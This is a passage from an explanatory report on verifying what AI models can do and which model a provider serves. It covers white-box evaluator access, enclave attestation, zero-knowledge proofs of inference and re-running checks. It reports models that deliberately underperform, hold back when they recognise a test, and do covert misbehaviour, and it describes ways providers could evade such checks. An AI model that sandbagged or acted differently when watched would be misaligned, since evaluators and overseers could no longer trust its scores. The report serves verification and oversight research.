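None of the 33 models had been trained to underperform, so the method might not work on a model like Cedar. The traces were also easily weakened: when the researchers mixed the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify its subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A developer could therefore hide a change by mixing it into ordinary training, though in these experiments mixing sometimes made the models learn the intended lesson less well.

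### The case for white-box access

The methods require different things of the provider:

| Method | What the evaluator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reading answers and trying prompts | Text | The model convincingly imitates a weaker one |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Fine-tuning access and at least one good answer | Honest models improve too; the examples come from the wrong kind of task |
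| Adding noise | Permission to alter the weights, but not to read them | The lock survives the noise, or the noise ruins the ability first |
| Probes | Activations | Harmless habits set them off; the baseline is unreliable |
| Comparing activations | Activations from this model and an earlier version | The developer mixed in unrelated training data |

Evaluators of closed models can use most of these only if the developer agrees. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the research institute AVERI, argues for white-box access. Apollo's main concern is that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the model o3. When it removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When it inserted such remarks in a related experiment,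 the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Standard API access does not let researchers edit a model's reasoning like this.

Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. Apollo cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 0.8% of the time, while methods that examine the model's activations found signs of it 6.5% of the time.

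Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to see a model's full reasoning and activations, fine-tune it, and test versions with fewer safeguards. It thinks they should have the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it. For example, if the developer's testers use steering to make a model treat a test as real, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo carries out such evaluations itself, so it would benefit from the change, but the o3 experiment is good evidence that text alone can mislead evaluators.

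This argument is more about deceptive models than dishonest developers. The same access would help against both if the developer supplies it honestly. For example, when an evaluator fine-tunes a model through an API, the developer could start from a weaker snapshot or barely train the model, and the evaluator would see only that the score hardly changed.

### Who hid the ability

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on one correct answer and its score on a hacking test rises from 20% to 60%. The developer may have trained the model to fail, or training that had another purpose may have taught it to hold back. Taylor and colleagues also describe accidental causes, such as an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge that only suppressed it. Training against refusals could have a similar effect if the model gives poor answers instead of refusing openly. It is also possible that nobody had found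 the right way to prompt the model before.

Any of these explanations could account for the rise in the score. A probe doesn't show which one is correct either, since a model that a developer trained to deceive and one that came to deceive by itself could both produce high readings.

A model's written reasoning can help show why it underperformed. In one of its wrong answers, Mistral Large wrote that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, which links the failure to the developer's note. But a model that has learned to underperform automatically, as Cedar did, can do so without reasoning about it. Evaluators would then need records of the training data and the code, or interviews with the people who did the work.

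A hidden ability is dangerous whoever hid it, so the cause may not matter much when deciding whether to release a model. The cause matters more when an evaluator is deciding whether to believe the developer's other claims.

### When the weights are clean

All methods that examine or retrain a model work only if the alteration is in the copy being examined. If the provider adds a hidden prompt, steering vector or adapter only while serving requests, researchers who receive the unaltered weights will find nothing wrong. Inspecting Fable 5's weights, for example, could not have revealed its hidden limits.

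Researchers can partly protect themselves by repeating the capability tests on the copy of the weights they inspect. If the model fails a hacking test through the API but passes it when run from those weights, they have found a discrepancy and learned what the weights can do. If they test only through the API and use the weights only to look for signs of deception, they may conclude that the low score was genuine.

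Repeating the tests does not help if the provider supplies a weaker model under the stronger one's name. Yew, for example, looked larger than the small Llama but had no hidden ability for fine-tuning or noise to recover, and the correct verdict in the game was that it was harmless. A developer who supplied a model like Yew in place of its best one could pass every test for underperformance, because the model the researchers received would be performing at its full ability.

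## Secure hardware that attests which model is running

Researchers can use secure hardware to check which model they have been given. A chip that neither side can easily tamper with records which programs and files it has loaded, then signs the record. This signed record, called an attestation, is not evidence that the model is safe or performing at its best.

### Fingerprints and signed reports

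A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single number in a model's weights gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

A developer can publish the hash of a model's weights while keeping the weights secret. This is a commitment, because the developer can't later pass off a different file as the original to anyone able to hash it. Nobody could guess billions of weights from their hash, but a short text is easier. If a system prompt is one of a million likely sentences, an outsider can hash all of them and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer joins a long random number $r$ to the text $t$ before hashing:

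$$c = H(r \,\|\, t)$$

The developer publishes $c$ and can later show $r$ and $t$ to an auditor, who repeats the calculation.

A commitment doesn't show which file a server is running. Showing this requires a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or change. The chip maker puts secret numbers into each chip during manufacture, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

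When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The chip combines these hashes into a running measurement:

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(x_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th component, such as the operating system or the program that runs the model. Altering any component changes every later value. The weights are usually too large to include at start-up, so the measured program hashes them when they arrive and adds the result to the report.

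The chip then signs the report, which also contains a random number that the researcher has just chosen and a public key that the enclave has just created. The researcher, or software acting for her, goes through four steps:

1. She checks the signature and follows the certificate back to the chip maker.
2. She looks for her random number, which rules out an old report.
3. She compares the measurements with the ones she expects.
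4. She encrypts her message with the enclave's public key, so that only the enclave she has checked can read it.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the third step takes the most preparation. The researcher can interpret a measurement only if she knows which software produces it. If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always gives an identical file, she can rebuild it and calculate the expected value. She can also rely on other people to do this, because even one person who gets a different value can expose the substitution by publishing it.

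The software must also prevent changes to itself after the chip has measured it. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, where an administrator could edit the code after the chip had signed the report. They also speculate that if a model tried to alter its own weights, the hash would stop matching and the system would halt. That would require software that keeps measuring itself, because a start-up measurement doesn't detect later changes.

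### One evaluation from start to finish

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that runs from the test to the public service. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model refuses harmful requests, and an evaluator has 500 test questions to keep secret. The evaluation would go like this:

1. The developer publishes the hash of the model's weights. The evaluator agrees on the questions and the test program with a regulator, and publishes their hashes.
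2. An enclave starts from publicly available software, creates a pair of keys and publishes an attestation containing the public key.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation, encrypt their files for that enclave and send them.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes the files. It runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area from which neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
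5. The test program produces a single score. The enclave signs a statement linking the score to the hashes and publishes it in a log that both sides can read.
6. Later, the provider starts another enclave to serve customers. Its software reads the log, hashes the weights that the provider loads and stops if they are not the tested ones.
7. A customer's software checks the new enclave's attestation before sending a question. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the question, the model and the test score.

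The statement in step 5 has the form

$$A = \mathrm{Sign}\big(m,\; H(M),\; H(C),\; H(D),\; R\big)$$

where $m$ is the measurement of the enclave's software, $M$ the weights, $C$ the test program, $D$ the questions and $R$ the score. If the developer sends weaker weights than the ones it committed to, $H(M)$ won't match the published hash. If it committed to a weaker model from the start, the test will go smoothly, and the deception will fail only at step 6, when the provider tries to load its real product.

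Releasing only a score protects the questions. But METR advises evaluators to check whether a refusal or a bug caused each failure, and they need the model's answers to do that. The two sides can instead agree that the enclave will send encrypted answers to the evaluator.

### What the fingerprint has to cover

A fingerprint of the weights alone would not detect the three methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5, since none of them needs to change the weights file. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have the same fingerprint, though only Fable 5 had the hidden limits.

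Schnabl and colleagues include the enclave's base software as well as the weights. If the developer writes a system prompt into that software, changing the prompt changes the measurement. If the operator supplies the prompt after start-up, it doesn't. Everything that shapes an answer therefore has to be part of the measured software or go through the hash function as it loads:

| Part of the service | What to measure | What could go unnoticed otherwise |
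|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full text, and the template that adds dates or user details | A hidden instruction |
| Adapters | Every adapter file, and the code that chooses between them | Extra training that affects only some answers |
| Steering | The vectors, their strengths and layers, and the code that adds them | A push applied while the model runs |
| Filters | The classifier's weights, its threshold, and what happens to a flagged request | Weaker answers on chosen topics |
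| Router | Its code, the models it can choose and any lists of accounts | A different model for researchers |
| Other settings | Temperature, numerical precision and reasoning budget | Longer reasoning for a benchmark operator |

The measured program must also refuse to load anything outside this list. Otherwise, an operator could run the vLLM plug-in that accepts a steering vector with each request, and the enclave's fingerprint would be the same whether or not the operator ever sent one.

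The router is a special case because part of it has to run outside the enclave to direct requests between machines. Because the requests are encrypted, that part can delay or drop them but can't read them or add text to them. If it sends a request to a different server, that server won't have the private key needed to decrypt it.

The measured software can still read everything inside the enclave, and it may contain a rule that attaches an adapter when a certain account asks about a certain subject. Every user would then see the same fingerprint, even though some would get altered answers. A matching fingerprint shows that two people are using the same program, but someone has to read the program to learn whether it handles their requests the same way.

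Developers regard much of this code as a trade secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code, provided that those parts use only operations from an agreed list of basic mathematical steps, none of which could send data out of the enclave. This protects the evaluator's questions well but does little against covert modification, because adding a steering vector requires only multiplication and addition, which any such list has to allow. To rule out covert modification, the developer would have to show the hidden code to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could then publish the hash of the code they had read.

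Frequent updates create more work because the fingerprint changes whenever a provider edits its system prompt or adjusts a filter, and strictly speaking the old test score no longer applies to the new configuration. But if the provider logs every version, researchers can see exactly when something changed instead of inferring it from statistics, as they must now.

### Trials so far

Schnabl and colleagues built a small prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. It had little memory and used ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run language models, so they chose Llama-3.1-8B and compressed its weights to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 51.4% inside the enclave. The same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two setups without an enclave, so the enclave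 doesn't seem to have affected the answers. A less compressed version scored 58.9% on a GPU.

The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU, so a 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds. The paper puts the cost at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors without an enclave and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The 21.7 figure looks too low. By the paper's own prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The figure instead matches the cost of ordinary processors without an enclave relative to a GPU.

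Because large models may not fit in an enclave, the design also lets a developer compress a model inside one and obtain a signed statement linking the two versions. The developer could then have the compressed model audited and serve the full one. The statement proves where the compressed model came from, but the two can behave differently, as the gap of more than seven points on MMLU suggests. If the compressed model were also weaker at dangerous tasks, the audit would make the full model look safer than it is.

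The nonprofit OpenMined, which makes software for working with private data, organised a trial with GPUs in 2024. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how Anthropic and UK AISI took part, using GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of their confidential files. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

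Another OpenMined project, with the AI research group EleutherAI, examined training data instead of a model. An outside evaluator wrote a program to search more than 200,000 private documents for those about three biological agents, and tested it on made-up data. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real documents and checked the results before releasing a summary. The search found 79% of the known documents about one bacterium and 57% to 60% of those about two viruses. EleutherAI's account mentions no enclave, so the evaluator had to trust that the program had run on the promised data. The two groups left a way to verify this for future work.

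### The Gemini evaluation of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests to use an enclave for both a company's private model and an outsider's private questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that evaluators could not see Gemini's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the 2024 trial used only public material.

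The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap member of its family. AVERI, a research institute, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Nobody had shown these prompts to a model before, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

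Google streamed the weights into an enclave on its own cloud service, on a machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU. OpenMined's PySyft software showed each side the other's code and ran nothing until both had approved. AVERI decrypted the answers and graded them itself. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report on the results and nobody published a safety score.

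The arrangement looks strong for its main aim, which was to keep test questions out of Google's future training data, but it is weaker as a check on the developer. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini relied on proprietary code that would have been too difficult to replace, so AVERI could not have all of it inspected or limited to the agreed operations, and went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its measurement, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

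Google therefore trained the model, ran the data centre and vouched for the report. An evaluator worried about accidental leaks could reasonably accept that, but one who suspected Google of substituting a model would learn much less, because most of the evidence came from Google.

*Double Blind Evals* also does not describe any comparison between the weights in the enclave and those behind the public Gemini service. The pilot showed that two organisations can run a test using secret questions and secret weights, but not whether the tested model was the one customers were using.

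### Safety tests the public can replay

A developer could also use attestation to make its own safety tests publicly verifiable. It would first add a hash to the name of every deployed snapshot, so that two different models called "Model 4.5" could be told apart. It would then run the system card tests inside an enclave and keep a permanent record of the full transcripts, the input hashes and the attestation.

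Finally, the developer would place a copy of the exact system with an independent custodian. The custodian would release it under conditions fixed in advance, for example once openly available models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then hash the released copy, run the tests again and compare the transcripts. Until then, cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware could link particular answers to the committed model.

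For an exact replay, the developer would have to fix the sampling, batch size and order of calculations so that the model gave the same answer every time. Otherwise, people replaying the tests would have to compare the answers statistically.

A complete record of one run can also mislead if the developer did ten runs and published the best. The developer could prevent this by announcing each run in a public log before it starts, so that a missing result would stand out. The custodian would need the prompts, filters and other settings as well as the weights, because otherwise the replayed tests would cover only part of the system. Since the release might come years after the model was in use, the threat of exposure would deter cheating more than it would protect people who relied on the original tests.

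### Physical attacks and trust in the chip maker

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on secure enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server. The first two worked only with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works against the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. The researchers said they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). Anyone with such a key could sign a report about software that had never run.

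*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged attestation report with meaningless measurements that passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. The problem extends to GPUs because Nvidia's attestation depends on the enclave in the main processor.

Intel replied in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that its enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD took the same position. After the Battering RAM attack, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, according to SecurityWeek, and the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory.

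Intel's reply makes sense for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, since the cloud company has good reason to keep intruders away from its servers. It is less reassuring when the hardware is used to check an AI developer that owns the building housing it. If the machine were moved to the evaluator's premises, the evaluator could use a physical attack to steal the weights. A data centre run by a third company would suit both sides better, if that company had no stake in the result.

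Even without a physical attack, everyone has to trust the chip maker, which issues the certificates and writes the lowest layers of the chip's software. Outsiders cannot inspect or rebuild those layers. Trask and colleagues reply that the layers are the same for every user of the hardware, so an operator cannot alter them to target one victim. They also argue that a false report would normally require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. That argument doesn't apply to the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, because Amazon supplied both the cloud service and the enclave technology.

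Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same evaluation on enclaves from several makers. Anyone faking the result would have to forge every report, but breaking into any one enclave would be enough to steal the weights or the questions. Suppose each of three makers' enclaves has a 5% chance of being broken. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three are broken is one in 8,000, while the chance that at least one is broken rises to about 14%. The failures may well be correlated, since the TEE.fail attack worked against both Intel and AMD.

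### Cost at the scale of frontier models

Much of the prototype's overhead came from running a language model without a GPU. Trask and colleagues expect an overhead of less than 5% with GPUs that support enclaves, but they take that figure from Nvidia and did not measure it in the Gemini test.

A larger trial gives similar results for ordinary use. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights. On eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, turning on the enclave protections made the model 6.7% slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in the result.

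The overhead rose to 33.4% when Pour Demain used software that copies out the model's activations. The GPU runs at nearly full speed in an enclave, but its communication with the main processor slows down because the machine encrypts it. Normally the processor sends a whole sequence of instructions at once. To copy activations, the software had to send them step by step, which required many more encrypted messages. In a separate comparison, the enclave protections slowed the model by 11.1% in normal operation, 33.1% when instructions were sent step by step, and 38.3% when the copying software was also running, so the copying itself made little difference.

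Even so, the result is encouraging for researchers who study a model's internals, because an enclave can tie the activations they receive to a particular set of weights. Most of the delay comes from running the model step by step rather than from the enclave. In the same comparison, running it this way without enclave protections made the model about three and a half times slower.

The largest models need many machines. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, enough to fill 25 GPUs like the one in the Gemini test, not counting working memory. Trask and colleagues list encrypted clusters of machines as their next step. OpenMined had warned in its earlier trial that such clusters could leak information about a model through the timing of messages between GPUs.

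For now, Trask and colleagues consider people's time a bigger obstacle than computing. Two organisations have to negotiate a legal agreement and review each other's code, then restart the review when the code changes. A provider that updates its service every week would need a much faster process.

### From the tested model to the served one

An attestation applies only to the enclave that signed it. After a test, the developer can switch that enclave off and serve the public from ordinary servers with different weights, and the signed score will still be genuine. The last two steps in the procedure by Schnabl and colleagues close this gap, but only if the developer also runs its public service in enclaves and customers check the reports.

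If it does, researchers can compare two accounts by checking whether two 64-character strings match, instead of collecting hundreds of answers from each account. They will notice even a change that affects one answer in a million, as long as the measurement covers the whole configuration.

However, the checks have to be automatic. A customer asks for the attestation before sending a question, so the provider can tell who is checking. It could give those customers the attested service and send everyone else to an ordinary server. This would be much harder if the standard app and programming tools refused to connect without a valid attestation, because everyone using them would then be checking. The provider often writes those tools too, so outsiders would need to be able to inspect them or write their own.

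Attestation can show that a particular model ran in a particular enclave, but not that no other version is running elsewhere. A developer might serve every customer from attested enclaves and still give its own staff a stronger model on machines that outsiders never connect to. To rule that out, an evaluator would need evidence about all the developer's computers, including those with no enclave to sign a report.

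## Cryptographic proofs and re-running the computation

Researchers can also check an answer without relying on an enclave at the provider. The provider can send a mathematical proof that the answer came from particular weights, or a trusted party that holds the weights can run the request again and compare the results.

### What a proof of inference shows

The provider starts by publishing a commitment to its weights, $W$. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement that the provider later proves as

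$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $r$ is the seed for the random choice of words, and $F$ is an exact description of the calculation. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the seed can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

Checking a proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation. Sable and many similar systems use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a long list of numbers adds up to a certain total. Suppose the prover has committed to the formula $g(a,b) = 1 + 2a + b$ and claims that its four values, with $a$ and $b$ each set to 0 or 1, add up to 10.

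1. The prover adds up the values for both settings of $b$, leaves $a$ open and sends the result, $3 + 4a$. The verifier tries $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random value for $a$, say 5, which turns $3 + 4a$ into 23. The prover sends $g(5,b) = 11 + b$. The verifier tries $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, gets 11 and 12, and confirms that they add up to 23.
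3. The verifier picks a random value for $b$, say 8, which gives 19, and asks the prover to open the commitment at that one point. Since $g(5,8)$ is 19, the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false line in step 1, which could cross the true line at only one point. Unless the verifier happened to pick that point, the prover would have to send another false line in step 2, and the commitment would almost certainly expose it in step 3. Each round halves the list, so a billion numbers take only 30 rounds. Sable picks the verifier's random points from about $2^{124}$ possible values, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The prover can also replace the verifier's random choices with a hash of its own earlier messages, which lets anyone check the finished proof later.

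### Proofs of evaluations and of language models

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to benchmarks. The developer runs the benchmark, makes a proof for each answer and publishes the proofs with the score. Anyone can then confirm that a model with the committed weights earned that score, though the proofs reveal the model's general architecture. The paper demonstrated this on small models, such as classifiers for handwritten digits and a language model built to replicate GPT-2. The language model needed a separate proof for every token it generated.

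In the same year, a system called zkLLM handled Llama-2-13B, which has 13 billion weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM took 986 seconds to make the commitments and 803 seconds to prove one run of the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) gives 803 seconds as the time needed to check the proof. That looks like a mistake, because *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 2.36 seconds to check a zkLLM proof for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2.

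Smaller models also became much quicker to prove. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds to prove GPT-2, compared with 3,601 for an older system on the same hardware. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took less than 25 seconds, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

Two systems from 2026 prove much larger models at useful speeds. Solberg, who works for the company MoonMath.ai, built Sable, and Anthropic built FlashProve. The FlashProve figures here come from Solberg's comparison of the two:

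| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 117 million weights | One run in under 25 seconds | 101 KB | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | One run in 388 seconds | 183 KB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

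These are mostly the developers' own timings, which others may not match. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that the public release of zkLLM, run on a different GPU, took about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers, nearly twice the published time for Llama-2-13B.

### The cost of proving a 1,000-question evaluation

FlashProve, the fastest of these systems, can prove 111 tokens a second on one GPU. At that rate, proving 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that each fill its 1,024-token window would take about 2.6 hours. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour, the proofs would cost less than $8.

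By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the window. This suits a multiple-choice test where the answer is a single letter. To check a 500-token answer this way, the provider would need 500 proofs, and the whole evaluation would take one GPU about 53 days. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored answer in one proof, but by a looser standard than requiring each token to be the model's top choice.

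A Sable proof covers every token of an answer, as well as the random choices between words and the rule for when to stop. With 4,096 tokens per question, 1,000 proofs would take one GPU about 26 hours and cost $64 at the price Solberg uses. The proofs would fill 141 GB, and one processor core would need about five hours to check them. Sable could be used for an open-weight model but not a closed one, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, or 20 evaluations of 1,000 proofs each.

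Karvonen and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs impractical in 2025, partly because fully proving every token of a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days at zkLLM's speed. The newer systems have made that estimate out of date for evaluations, but proving all of a provider's traffic would still take a great deal of computation, since a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

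### The model inside the proof

Sumcheck works on exact whole numbers, but providers normally run models with rounded decimals. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a whole-number version, whose answers can differ. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the usual 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two other models score within two points of the 16-bit versions on benchmarks, so the differences seem to have little effect on overall ability. But a valid proof applies to the whole-number version, so it applies to the public service only if the provider serves that version.

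*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by leaving the provider's software unchanged. The software records the intermediate results of a run, and the provider commits to them. Hashing then picks random blocks of the calculation, and the provider proves that each was correct to within normal rounding error. The claims need outside checks, because the system has produced full-size proofs only for small models and Song is an independent researcher whose preprint appeared in November 2026.

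At the default settings, a provider could also do just under half of the computation wrongly and still pass. Song chose this limit to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model, and says that small tampering with the answers is outside the system's scope. A steering vector added at one layer would leave nearly all the other blocks correct, so it would fall well within the limit. The limit can be lowered to 10%, but the provider then has to prove about 6.6 times as many samples.

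The two designs also treat hidden prompts differently. To check a Sable proof, the verifier needs the full text that went into the model, so the proof would fail if the provider left out a sentence. Song lets the provider commit to its hidden prompts and keep them secret. The verifier can then confirm that the prompts have not changed, but cannot read them.

### Why re-running gives slightly different numbers

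A trusted party that holds the weights can check an answer without cryptography by running the model again. Checking is faster than producing the original answer because the model generates text one token at a time, while the verifier already has the whole text and can process all the tokens together. Karvonen and colleagues say checking is often three to five times faster per token.

A second run rarely matches the first exactly, even on identical hardware, because batch size affects how the server rounds its calculations. Some models also send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and other customers' tokens competing for the same sub-networks can change where it goes. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a large Qwen model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though they always took the most likely token.

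Providers can prevent most of this variation by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A verifier with the same chip and software could then require an exact match. But large services often run several kinds of chip, so a practical check has to allow for small differences.

### How TOPLOC sets its tolerance

Ong and colleagues, most of them at the company Prime Intellect, noticed that rounding errors mostly affect small activations and leave large ones almost unchanged. In their method, TOPLOC, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It packs them into a 258-byte record, so a 512-token answer needs about 4 KB of records. The verifier later runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations.

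A computer stores 6.5 as $1.625 \times 2^2$, where 2 is the exponent and the digits after the point form the mantissa. For ordinary 16-bit calculations, TOPLOC rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree. It also rejects the record if the mantissas of the numbers whose exponents agree differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8.

Ong and colleagues chose these limits after comparing honest runs on different GPUs and software, where at most 28 exponents disagreed. They then tried several alterations:

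- They added hidden system prompts that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid the subjects of homelessness and poverty, or praise tacos. At least 67 exponents disagreed every time.
- They substituted other models, and at least 125 exponents disagreed.
- They ran a model at 16 bits when the verifier expected 32, and the mantissas were far outside the limits.

TOPLOC detected all of these alterations and raised no false alarms. The researchers set the limits using some of the same data, so the perfect score may overstate its accuracy, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. The test questions came from a large collection of everyday requests, and most probably had nothing to do with tacos or homelessness. The method can therefore detect a hidden prompt even when the answer looks normal, which is hard to do by comparing text.

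The margin was much smaller between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations. Ong and colleagues also warn that light fine-tuning or minor changes to a prompt would be significantly harder to detect. They did not test steering vectors.

A dishonest provider can also get around the check by generating an answer with a hidden prompt or a weaker model, then running the finished text through the genuine model and recording those activations. The record would match perfectly, because TOPLOC confirms only how the genuine model processes the text, not that it wrote the text. This takes some extra computing, which defeats the purpose if the provider wants to save money, but a provider that wants to weaken certain answers may accept the extra computing.

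### How DiFR checks the choice of words

Karvonen and colleagues closed this loophole by checking the random choices as well. Most serving software picks the next token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. The seed fixes the noise, so a verifier with the same seed should nearly always get the same token. Let $t^*$ be the provider's token and $\hat{t}$ the verifier's. The gap between them is

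$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

where $\ell$ is a token's score, $g$ is its noise and $T$ is the temperature. If both sides pick the same token, $\delta$ is zero. If the verifier's token totals 9.1 and the provider's totals 9.0, the gap is 0.1 and rounding could easily explain it. A text written by another model would produce many larger gaps.

To set the tolerance, the verifier measures these gaps in honest runs on trusted machines. When it checks a run, it caps extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens and flags the run if the average is higher than honest runs would produce. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

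The test distinguished weights rounded to 4 bits from genuine ones almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a milder change, in which the server stores its cached results for earlier tokens at 8 bits. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even after 10,000 tokens, if the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. Allowing for more kinds of hardware requires a wider tolerance, which makes small changes harder to detect.

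Karvonen and colleagues also designed a version that compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens but, like TOPLOC, it does not check how the provider chose the words.

Their controlled experiments did not include altered prompts or substituted models. The closest evidence is their survey of five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the services that differed from the reference used an older template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The researchers ran the survey at temperature zero so that they didn't need seeds, but they point out that a cheating provider could serve the genuine model only at that setting.

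### Sampling live traffic

Re-running a sample of requests already works in at least one large project. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model that Prime Intellect trained with the help of computers it did not control. Those computers generated answers and attached TOPLOC records, and a checker tested batches chosen at random. Operators were rewarded for valid batches and penalized for invalid ones, and could not tell in advance which batches the checker would test.

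A closed model would need an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights. The provider would log each request with its full prompt, settings, seed and answer, and publish a hash of the log before the auditor chose a sample. Customers would also need a way to confirm that their own requests were in the log, because otherwise the provider could leave out the ones it had altered.

Having an auditor re-run a random sample of requests would be far more efficient than comparing text from outside, because the auditor needs to find and recognise only one altered answer, while an outsider has to detect a shift in the average. If the provider altered the answers to 0.03% of requests, a random sample of about 10,000 would probably include at least one.

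Recognising an altered answer requires a very low false-alarm rate. At 1%, the auditor would get about 100 false alarms in that sample and only about three altered answers. TOPLOC raised no false alarms in its experiments, but the tests on different GPUs used only 400 prompts, too few to rule out a rate of, say, one in 1,000. The auditor could re-run suspicious answers on the same type of chip the provider had used, which would allow a narrower tolerance.

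The auditor would also read customers' conversations, which many customers would not accept. Proofs avoid this if customers check their own answers. South and colleagues suggest that a customer could challenge the provider to prove an answer it has already given. The provider can answer customers at normal speed and produce the proof later if it keeps the necessary data. If it cannot produce a proof that matches the published commitment, it fails the challenge. At Sable's speed, proving one answer in every 1,000 would increase the provider's computation by 4% to 5%.

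### What each method can establish

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-running by a trusted party |
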